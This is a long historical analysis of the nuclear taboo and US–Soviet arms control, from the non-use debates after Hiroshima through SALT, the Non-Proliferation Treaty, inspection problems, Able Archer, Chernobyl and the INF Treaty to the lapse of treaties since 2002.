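In 1965 the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen described an imaginary cannon to State Department planners. It would use a nuclear explosion, perhaps inside the United States, to hurl ordinary explosives at a battlefield hundreds of miles away. The enemy would suffer no nuclear effects, but every planner opposed it. If they had cared only about fallout, civilian deaths or retaliation in kind, some of them should have been interested. Cohen had a grievance, since he had lost his influence in Washington because of his enthusiasm for small nuclear weapons. But Schelling saw the same reaction in the 1970s, when arms control and energy experts dismissed without argument a proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny hydrogen bombs in caverns.

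Another clue is that countries without nuclear weapons have attacked nuclear-armed countries or their forces. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) lists several, including China in 1950, Egypt and Syria in 1973, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1991. They may have relied on a taboo to prevent a nuclear reply, or simply judged that their aims were too limited to provoke one.

The explanations also have different implications for whether nuclear weapons will be used in the future. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, distinguish the belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves from the belief that killing civilians is wrong. Someone who held only the second belief might accept a small, accurate nuclear weapon, but someone who held the first would still object to it.

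None of the four explanations covers every case. Lack of bombs and targets mattered in 1950, fear of opinion mattered from then on, and by 1991 senior officials had stopped treating the bomb as an option. Schelling's account fits this change best. The horror of the bombings cannot explain it alone, because they were just as terrible in 1953, when Eisenhower wanted to destroy the taboo. Every government also knows what happened at Hiroshima, yet Tannenwald (2021), in *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, judges the taboo weak in Pakistan and at risk in India.

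### What ordinary people would accept

Since 2013 researchers have tested the taboo with survey experiments, in which groups of people read slightly different versions of a story to see which details change their answers. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino began with a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda. According to Goddard and Larkin, they found "relatively little evidence" that moral rules constrained the American public. People preferred ordinary weapons if they would work as well, but accepted nuclear weapons if those would work better.

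Later experiments by members of the same group, some with Janina Dill, found much the same in other settings. Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used an imagined war with Iran. Results were also similar among the British, French and Israeli publics. Support fell as expected civilian deaths rose, so people were not indifferent to the victims, but they did not object absolutely to using nuclear weapons.

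Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a central question from the Iran study and added others about ethics and international law. They found that rules against targeting civilians had a significant effect on American opinion. Other researchers found that support fell when people read about the disadvantages of using nuclear weapons. A president's opponents would make those arguments, so experiments that leave them out probably overstate how much support a real proposal would keep.

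A more basic reply is that officials, not the public, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The officials who restrained Eisenhower and Johnson had read the war plans and had to deal with the allies. Reid Pauly studied Cold War war games in which experienced officials and officers played out crises, and found that players worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers. This is better evidence about elites than a survey of voters, although war games, like surveys, put no lives at risk.

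The reply only partly defends the taboo. Public protest was one of the main things that held Nixon back, and if voters would have forgiven him, his restraint rested partly on a misjudgement. A future president who read the surveys might not make the same mistake. But Nixon also had to worry about foreign governments, and the protests he faced in 1969 were real.

### If the bombings had never happened

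If Japan had surrendered in July 1945, the world would have known the atomic bomb only from tests. During the Korean War, Truman would not have felt the revulsion that Hiroshima caused in him, which Tannenwald thinks was critical, and nobody could have accused the United States of using atomic bombs on Asians a second time. But bombs would still have been scarce and needed for Europe, and those reasons might have been enough to prevent their use in 1950.

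Without Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the earlier restraints on using nuclear weapons would not have been enough in 1953. By then the United States had 1,187 of them, and President Eisenhower wanted to treat them like any other weapon. The main argument against him in the National Security Council was that world opinion opposed their use. That opposition would presumably have been weaker if nuclear weapons had never destroyed a city. If the Korean peace talks had also failed, a first use in Korea or China seems a real possibility. It would probably have involved battlefield weapons rather than hydrogen bombs. The common suggestion that Hiroshima spared the world a first use with much larger weapons therefore depends on that first use coming in a later war, most likely over Europe.

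By the time of such a war, people would have had reasons for horror other than Hiroshima and Nagasaki, since the Bravo test in 1954 showed both governments what hydrogen bombs could do. If the bombings prevented a later nuclear attack, they probably did so in the nine years before Bravo. But they also let people cite Japan as proof that atomic bombs win wars and save lives.

Schelling also asked what would have happened if Truman had used the bomb again in Korea. The horror might have doubled, or soldiers and politicians might have learned that nuclear weapons worked well against an enemy who had none. Schelling did not claim to know which. A third bombing might have destroyed the taboo against nuclear weapons, which is a reason to doubt that destroying a city automatically creates one.

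The political scientist John Mueller argues that another war between the great powers was unlikely after 1945 even without nuclear weapons, because they had already learned from the Second World War how destructive such a war would be. If this is right, we can learn little about the effect of Hiroshima from the long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. But his argument cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where it was already at war.

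### Restraint without agreement

Non-use and arms control are different kinds of restraint. A president can decide alone not to use a weapon, but a treaty limiting weapons requires some negotiation, inspection and trust in the other side. The two also developed at different times. The taboo against use was already strong enough in 1953 that Dulles complained of spending "such vast sums on the production of weapons we cannot use", yet the United States went on producing them in much greater numbers. The decades of non-use therefore do not by themselves show that the bombings led to arms control, though writers often cite them as evidence that they did.

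Some restraint came from an unspoken bargain. In the 1960s the Soviet government denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on giving aircraft the ability to drop conventional bombs, which was useful only in a non-nuclear war. The Americans were building up their conventional forces for the same reason. Schelling considered this bargain the most important East–West arms understanding of the Cold War, except possibly the 1972 treaty on missile defences. It made nuclear war less likely without removing any warheads.

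Treaties can also strengthen the taboo. Schelling thought the best argument for a complete ban on nuclear tests was that nearly 200 countries would endorse the idea that nuclear weapons are not to be used. A link between treaties and non-use is therefore not enough to show that revulsion came before the treaties.

Private restraint did little to reassure the other side. McNamara said that he had advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that both had agreed. Official American policy still allowed first use, because the defence of Europe depended on threatening it. Soviet leaders had no access to these private conversations. In the summer of 1965, when Johnson had apparently already ruled out using the bomb in Vietnam, Soviet intelligence reported that the Americans might use it there, and the Kremlin took the reports seriously.

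## The non-proliferation treaty and the missile limits, 1963–1979

In the sixteen years after the 1963 test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from other countries and three agreements on their own missiles and missile defences. No city was destroyed by a nuclear weapon in those years, and no crisis was as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. Yet the two countries together had many more warheads in 1979 than in 1963.

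### What the agreements limited

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on, and all other members promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and agreed to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty did not limit the nuclear powers' own arsenals. France and China declined to join, as did India, Israel, Pakistan and several other countries. Carl Robichaud, in *Asterisk*, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

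The IAEA checked compliance with the treaty. Each country declared its nuclear material, and inspectors then measured it and monitored the declared plants (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The system repeatedly failed to find plants that countries had not declared, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections. The consultants of 1946 had predicted this weakness in any scheme that left dangerous plants under national control.

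The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited systems for shooting down incoming warheads, because a country with a good defence might hope to strike first and then stop the few missiles its enemy had left. The enemy would build more missiles to get through the defence. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, which the two governments later reduced to one.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles at the same summit. Together with the ABM Treaty, it is known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. SALT II, signed in June 1979, set equal ceilings and for the first time restricted missiles with several warheads, but the US Senate never approved it.

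| Agreement | What it capped | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The number of countries with nuclear weapons | The arsenals of countries that already had them; civilian enrichment |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defence sites | Research, and testing at agreed ranges |
| Interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years | Bombers; warheads per missile; accuracy |
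| SALT II, 1979 (unratified) | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, later 2,250, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles | Replacement of old missiles by more accurate ones; most shorter-range weapons |

The interim agreement's biggest gap was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A missile with MIRVs carries a small guided platform that releases several warheads one after another, each towards a different target. The United States began deploying them in 1970. By the late 1970s it had 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles on submarines with about ten each. Together they could deliver roughly 6,600 warheads. The agreement allowed this because it limited launchers, not warheads. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles, some of which carried up to ten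 warheads.

MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. If both sides have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles, an attacker uses up at least one missile for every missile it destroys and gains nothing. An attacker with ten warheads on each missile might destroy several enemy missiles with one of its own. So the limits of 1972 restrained the defences that might have upset mutual vulnerability, but not MIRVs, which threatened it just as much. Wolfsthal writes in *Why Arms Control?* (2020) that negotiated agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse. This is plausible for the ABM Treaty, since large defences would have given each side a reason to build more warheads, but nobody can say how many.

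The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, on terms that favored their own side. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment but allowed flight tests, which the Americans had nearly finished and the Soviets had not yet begun. Henry Kissinger said a few years later that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

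### Ideas that crossed the Iron Curtain

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson and Robert McNamara that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the ones to worry about. Five years later his government signed a treaty that left nearly all Soviet cities undefended. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the change largely to a community of American strategists and scientists who worked out the theory that stable deterrence required both sides to remain vulnerable. The American government adopted this theory as the basis for negotiation, and the idea spread to the Soviet Union.

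Because leaders had no experience of a war between two nuclear powers, Adler argues, their expectations depended on theories and models, and the people who supplied the models gained unusual influence. This is almost the opposite of the strong claim about Hiroshima, that experience teaches leaders what to fear.

The experts had reached their views in different ways. Schelling used game theory. Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, directed the staff of a 1957 government study of defence against nuclear attack. According to Adler, this work convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. Adler describes the experts as several factions that agreed on enough to oppose common rivals, while most senior officers found their theories odd.

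The ideas reached Moscow through the Pugwash conferences. Named after the Nova Scotia village where scientists from both blocs first met in 1957, the conferences began when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security policy. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the case against missile defences. Their Soviet colleagues were unpersuaded at first, but the discussions continued at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. In 1967 Andrei Sakharov, whose fallout calculations Khrushchev had published, wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of a moratorium on missile defences.

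The treaty's timing and content both fit Adler's account, and its content closely follows the American theory. But Soviet leaders also had a simpler reason to sign. The Americans were ahead in computers and electronics and had begun to build a defence of their own, so a Soviet leader who had never heard of stable deterrence might still have wanted to stop them. The scientists probably made the treaty easier to imagine and explain, but we cannot tell whether they changed any top leader's mind without better records from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

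### Limits as a way to compete

Not all American officials believed the theory they were promoting abroad. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reconstructs the argument inside the Nixon administration. Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, and Secretary of State William Rogers thought missile defences were inherently dangerous and wanted to ban them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American technology would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a twelve-site missile defence system called Safeguard. Kissinger, who was between the two camps, told Nixon in a May memo that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best."

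Congress disrupted Laird's plan. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard's first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would get two sites at most, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number. By April 1970 both camps could therefore support an American proposal for very low limits. The Soviets accepted the principle at once.

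The Pentagon then changed its mind when it seemed that Congress might pay for four sites to defend missile fields. Laird and Packard demanded a treaty that would give the United States four sites to the Soviets' one, and American negotiators spent most of a year on this and on a fallback of two to one. Laird and Packard next proposed that the United States place thousands of small interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviets kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

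The final treaty still contained much that Laird and Packard wanted. The United States could operate a site, continue research into new kinds of defence, and withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. Instead the negotiators had to write rules about the power of radars and the testing of anti-aircraft missiles. Maurer points out that Laird's side accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep its own options open.

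Brendan Green makes a related argument about the whole decade in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). In his account, American officials accepted limits on missile numbers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, because they expected to win a contest in accuracy, guidance and submarine warfare. The multiple-warhead missiles are good evidence for this.

The competitive explanation is the best documented of the three, because it rests on what officials wrote to each other in private. But it explains the American position better than it explains the agreement. The Soviets had to sign too, and Maurer acknowledges that the evidence of their motives is limited and mixed. It also leaves much to be explained by domestic politics. Johnson first proposed the talks partly because a race in missile defences would be expensive while he was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes. Laird favoured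 low limits only after the Senate had nearly refused him the money.

### Keeping other countries out

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Robichaud, he drew on a secret study by McNamara that named eight likely candidates over the next ten years, including China, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany. After China's first test, a committee that Johnson appointed urged a much greater effort to prevent other countries from following, and serious negotiations opened in Geneva in 1965.

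Moscow was most worried about West Germany. The United States had been planning a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several countries, including Germans. Soviet negotiators rejected any treaty that allowed this. Once Washington abandoned the fleet, the two governments made rapid progress on a text. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a German bomb, but their fear came from the memory of the 1941 invasion rather than from Hiroshima.

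The historian Francis Gavin argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, even to friendly countries, was one of the main aims of American strategy throughout the Cold War, comparable to containing the Soviet Union. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, extends this argument to arms control in general. He thinks both superpowers used the talks to seek stability but also to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that they feared such challenges might draw them into war with each other.

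This explanation fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty very well, because the two rivals gave up nothing they wanted to keep and other countries bore most of the restrictions. It fits the missile agreements less well, because they did bind the superpowers. However, having few missile defences in the world also suited the smaller nuclear powers, whose missiles could then get through.

Hiroshima may have mattered more to the countries that gave up the option of a bomb. Robichaud links the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons to the taboo against using them, which he traces to the details that emerged from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yet Sweden, Canada and Australia all considered building a bomb after those details were public. In the late 1960s Japan's government secretly commissioned a study of whether it could and should build nuclear weapons. The study advised against it, partly because a bomb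 would alarm Japan's neighbours and do little for its security. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. An ally's protection gave many countries a strong reason to forgo the bomb, and both superpowers pressured their allies to do so.

The treaty became much stronger after India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. The test killed nobody, but it showed that a country outside both alliances could use civilian technology to make a bomb. Exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, agreed on lists of equipment they would sell only under inspection. The CIA expected up to ten more countries to follow India. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. India's test is a fairly clear case of a warning event that led rivals to tighten an agreement, though it helped that they already had a treaty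 and that the danger came from third countries.

### Why inspection was so hard to accept

The test ban talks had stalled partly because Moscow suspected that inspectors would be spies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as a general problem. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is obeying a treaty may also see enough to help attack it.

Their model has one country that might arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal without inspectors can hold only if

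δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the first country expects to lose by cheating. *S* is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if its attempt to arm succeeds (probability λ), since the new weapons then become known, or if the attempt fails but the watcher detects it (probability τ). The right side is what the country might gain by cheating, which is the value of conflict to a newly armed country, *W*, minus what it would get if the deal collapsed, *V*, and minus the cost of the attempt, *k*. The factor δ discounts later gains and losses.

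Inspectors raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But they may also show the watcher where to strike. The watcher then has more to gain from a conflict and needs a bigger share to stay in the deal, so *S* shrinks. If *S* shrinks fast enough, no level of inspection will work.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three rivalries that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships because spies and newspapers could count them in the shipyards. Limiting armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service although he no longer had the banned weapons. What inspectors learned there could have helped the Americans overthrow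 him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

The CIA observed in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviets made much the same point in a 1959 proposal to the United Nations. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman compare the SALT talks with a 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers. The freeze required inspections, which the Soviets rejected. American officials privately concluded that they could not accept inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American warheads. By 1972 each side was willing to rely on its own satellites instead of inspections. Satellites could detect silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators limited launchers.

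That explains the form of the 1972 agreement better than anything else does, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why the freeze failed and SALT succeeded. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, although they improved a great deal over the decade. The balance of forces had also changed. As Coe and Vaynman note, a freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a large disadvantage, whereas by 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. Either the better satellites or the new balance might have been enough to make an agreement possible.

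### Sharing the locks

Helping a rival prevent accidents raises a similar problem. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a bomb without authorization. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had an interest in better Soviet locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the senior Pentagon official John McNaughton described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them.

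Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when the United States has shared such methods. The basic idea of a coded lock was simple enough to explain in a speech without revealing how an American warhead worked. More complex methods depend on practical knowledge that engineers can teach only by working together, which requires trust between the experts and permission from their governments. American and Russian weapons laboratories built that trust in the 1990s and shared a good deal. Chinese scientists were also interested in American help in that decade, but the US government held back.

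The refusal came despite contact between the United States and China on other nuclear matters. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Weapons were more sensitive, because details of a lock can reveal details of the bomb, and a rival with safer weapons may feel able to keep more of them ready to fire. To cooperate on weapon safety, both governments had to fear an accident and have a method they could share without giving away something more valuable.

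In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards, but neither had to show the other how they worked.

### How much fear explains

Instability was only part of the reason for treaties such as the ABM Treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives a common account in which the arms race made deterrence unstable and this led directly to such treaties. But the negotiators of 1972 did not restrict multiple warheads, even though these were among the most destabilizing weapons of the time, because a ban would have been hard to verify and the Americans were ahead.

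AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* names the Cuban crisis as the first impetus to true nuclear arms control. This holds for the agreements of 1963, but the missile limits came almost ten years after the crisis. Holloway's evidence suggests that the leaders already shared the belief by 1955 that nuclear war would be catastrophic, so this belief cannot explain why they agreed to the limits in 1972 and not before. By 1972, the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, satellites had made some limits verifiable, and the US Senate had become reluctant to pay for missile defences.

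The ABM Treaty nevertheless depended on a shared perception of threat, more than any other agreement up to 1979. Neither government would have agreed to leave its cities open to attack unless it believed that the other feared retaliation. But the fear was of the other side's arsenal, whose effects both governments knew from tests and calculations, and the arguments over the treaty were about radars, budgets and numbers of sites.

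Shared fear of nuclear war was not enough to get SALT II ratified once relations soured. President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. American senators were already arguing about whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. Nuclear war was still as terrible a prospect as it had been in June, and both governments went on observing most of the treaty's limits for several years without ratifying it.

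## Reductions in the 1980s, and the loss of treaties since 2002

In 1983 relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. In December 1987 the two countries agreed for the first time to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. This sequence is perhaps the best evidence since 1963 that fear can lead rivals to arms control. But most of the resulting limits have since disappeared, even though every government involved still knows what nuclear weapons can do.

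### Able Archer and "The Day After"

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where they could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been telling its foreign stations to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

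Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

Historians still disagree about how alarmed the Soviet leaders were. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that they had not expected an imminent war. A presidential advisory board disputed this in a secret 1990 review, released in 2015, and wrote that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, who used records from Warsaw Pact countries, thinks the scare is largely a myth, because those countries' intelligence services followed the exercise closely and knew what it was. The alert is hard to dismiss as a sign of alarm, but commanders may take precautions even when their political leaders don't expect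 war.

President Reagan's side is easier to document. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He was coming to believe that the other side was afraid too, and this belief is the fourth of the five links between a catastrophe and a treaty. But the entry does not mention Able Archer, and the most alarming reports about the exercise reached him only in 1984.

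In October Reagan had watched an advance copy of "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. He wrote that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. So the film did not make him doubt the weapons he was about to deploy. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November, but polls found little change in their views on arms policy.

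Some scholars date Reagan's turn towards negotiation to these weeks. He gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he had told the Soviet ambassador in February 1983 that he wanted better relations. Fear did not help the negotiations at the time. When the first Pershing II missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

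### Nuclear winter and the Geneva statement

In December 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a study in *Science* that gave leaders a new reason to fear nuclear war. They calculated that burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would absorb sunlight and cool the ground, an effect they called nuclear winter. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the interiors of continents fell far below freezing for months. Even 100 megatons might be enough to cause a nuclear winter if the bombs fell on cities. An attacker could therefore ruin its own harvests without any retaliation from the other side.

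Soviet scientists ran their own climate models and reached similar conclusions. By 1986, American researchers using a more detailed model were predicting milder cooling, which some of them compared to autumn. Even this milder cooling could have caused famine, but the disagreement made it easier for officials to discount the danger.

The effect of nuclear winter research on the two leaders is uncertain. Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in February 1985, comparing it to the "year in which there was no summer" after a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. The next month, the Pentagon told Congress that the research supported its existing policies, including the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against missiles. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been "a great stimulus" to act. This is direct testimony, but he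 gave it long afterwards, when he had reason to honour the scientists.

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, their joint statement declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used the same words in a radio address in April 1982, before Able Archer, the film or the *Science* paper, and said much the same to the Japanese parliament in November 1983. So the events of 1983 cannot have given him the idea, though they may have made him more anxious to convince Moscow that he meant it.

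The statement put in writing what, in Holloway's account, the leaders of both countries had known since 1955. It did not limit any weapons and served mainly to reassure Soviet officials, who had heard members of Reagan's administration talk about prevailing in a nuclear war.

### Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a badly run safety test, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness over the next few months. The authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, home to nearly 50,000 people. They made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

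Gorbachev first spoke about the Chernobyl accident on television on 14 May 1986. He said that the world's nuclear stockpiles contained thousands upon thousands of disasters far worse than Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had halted nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and he now extended the halt to 6 August 1986. He also invited Reagan to meet him in a European capital "or, say, in Hiroshima" to agree on a test ban. Reagan refused, and the United States went on testing. Hiroshima does appear in Soviet arms control policy here, but as a symbol in a public appeal that was also good publicity.

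Twenty years later Gorbachev wrote in a newspaper essay that Chernobyl "opened my eyes like nothing else". He explained that people could now imagine much more clearly what a nuclear bomb would do, and that experts had told him a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could contain a hundred Chernobyls. Hiroshima had never made the nuclear danger concrete for the Soviet public, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, recalled that after Chernobyl it stopped being abstract for his people.

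The Politburo records from 1986 are less dramatic. At a meeting on 3 July about the causes of the accident, Gorbachev berated the nuclear industry's leaders for telling him for thirty years that everything was safe. The discussion was mainly about reactor design, secrecy and blame. Gorbachev was plainly shaken, and he drew lessons about Soviet institutions as well as war. The later essay may make the lesson about war look more important than it was at the time.

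In January 1986, three months before the Chernobyl accident, he had also proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The accident therefore did not turn him against nuclear weapons, but it may have helped him overcome the Soviet habit of secrecy, which had blocked inspections since 1946. In the summer of 1986, the Soviet Union let American scientists set up earthquake detectors near its main nuclear test site. That September, at a conference in Stockholm on preventing war in Europe, it accepted foreign inspections of military manoeuvres on its territory for the first time.

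The accident's effect on nuclear safety is much easier to trace. Soviet experts gave a surprisingly frank account of the accident at an IAEA meeting in August. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, an IAEA conference in Vienna adopted two conventions, and both superpowers signed them. The Convention on Early Notification requires a country to report any accident whose radiation could reach another country and affect safety there. The report must give the time, place and nature of the release. Under the other convention, countries agree to help one another after an accident and to arrange this help through the IAEA.

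Few agreements between the rivals followed so directly from an event. The conventions dealt with failures that people had just seen, and every party could imagine being the next victim. But they were also easy to accept, because no government had to give up a reactor or a weapon or admit inspectors. The IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so the drafters had something to build on. The duty to report did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

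### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. The treaty allowed them to keep the nuclear material from the warheads and did not limit the long-range missiles that made up most of their striking power.

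For thirteen years each side could send inspectors to the other's missile bases at short notice and station them permanently outside one missile factory. But the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their different warheads emitted, so inspectors could check a missile without taking it apart.

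The Americans had long demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. When Gorbachev's government became willing in 1987 to accept very intrusive ones, American officials reduced their own demands, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American plants. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections have drawbacks even for a country that intends to obey the treaty.

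Four explanations compete for the credit.

The Soviet economy was under real strain. The country spent a much larger share of its income on its military than the United States did, and the price of oil, its main export, fell by about half in 1986. That October, before a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues that in a new arms race "we are at the limit of our capabilities", according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. But the INF Treaty itself saved little money, and the economy had struggled for years under earlier leaders who made no such deal.

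American military pressure best explains the terms of the INF Treaty. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when only the Soviet Union had modern ones, and many people thought he wanted Moscow to refuse. After the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe, Moscow could get them removed by accepting. Yet the same pressure had led Gorbachev's predecessors to leave the talks in 1983.

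The change of leader therefore seems essential. Gorbachev believed that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by making its rivals feel less safe, an idea he shared with Western European politicians and Soviet scientists who had attended the Pugwash meetings. At Reykjavik he and Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles depend on an agreement about SDI. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, had publicly urged him to separate the two issues and argued that such a defence would never work against a determined opponent.

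The remaining explanation is fear, which helps to explain why Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, wanted an agreement at all, and why Gorbachev put nuclear weapons ahead of other reforms. But fear was probably greatest in 1983, when the talks collapsed, and much lower in 1987. The deepest cuts came later still. The START I treaty of July 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and that autumn both governments withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. By then the Cold War was ending, and the two governments could disarm more easily because they feared each other less.

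### How the limits ended

| Treaty | What it limited | When it ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | June 2002 | The United States withdrew, citing missile threats from smaller states |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | August 2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
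| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side | February 2026 | It expired without a replacement |

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in 2002, arguing that it belonged to the Cold War. He said Russia was no longer an enemy, and he wanted defences against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did not treat it as an emergency. Sixteen years later he presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences. Both countries still had nuclear weapons when Bush gave up the treaty, but he thought the fear of retaliation behind it was out of date.

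The INF Treaty ended over compliance. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build hundreds of such missiles. Both complaints could have arisen even if no one had become less afraid of nuclear war.

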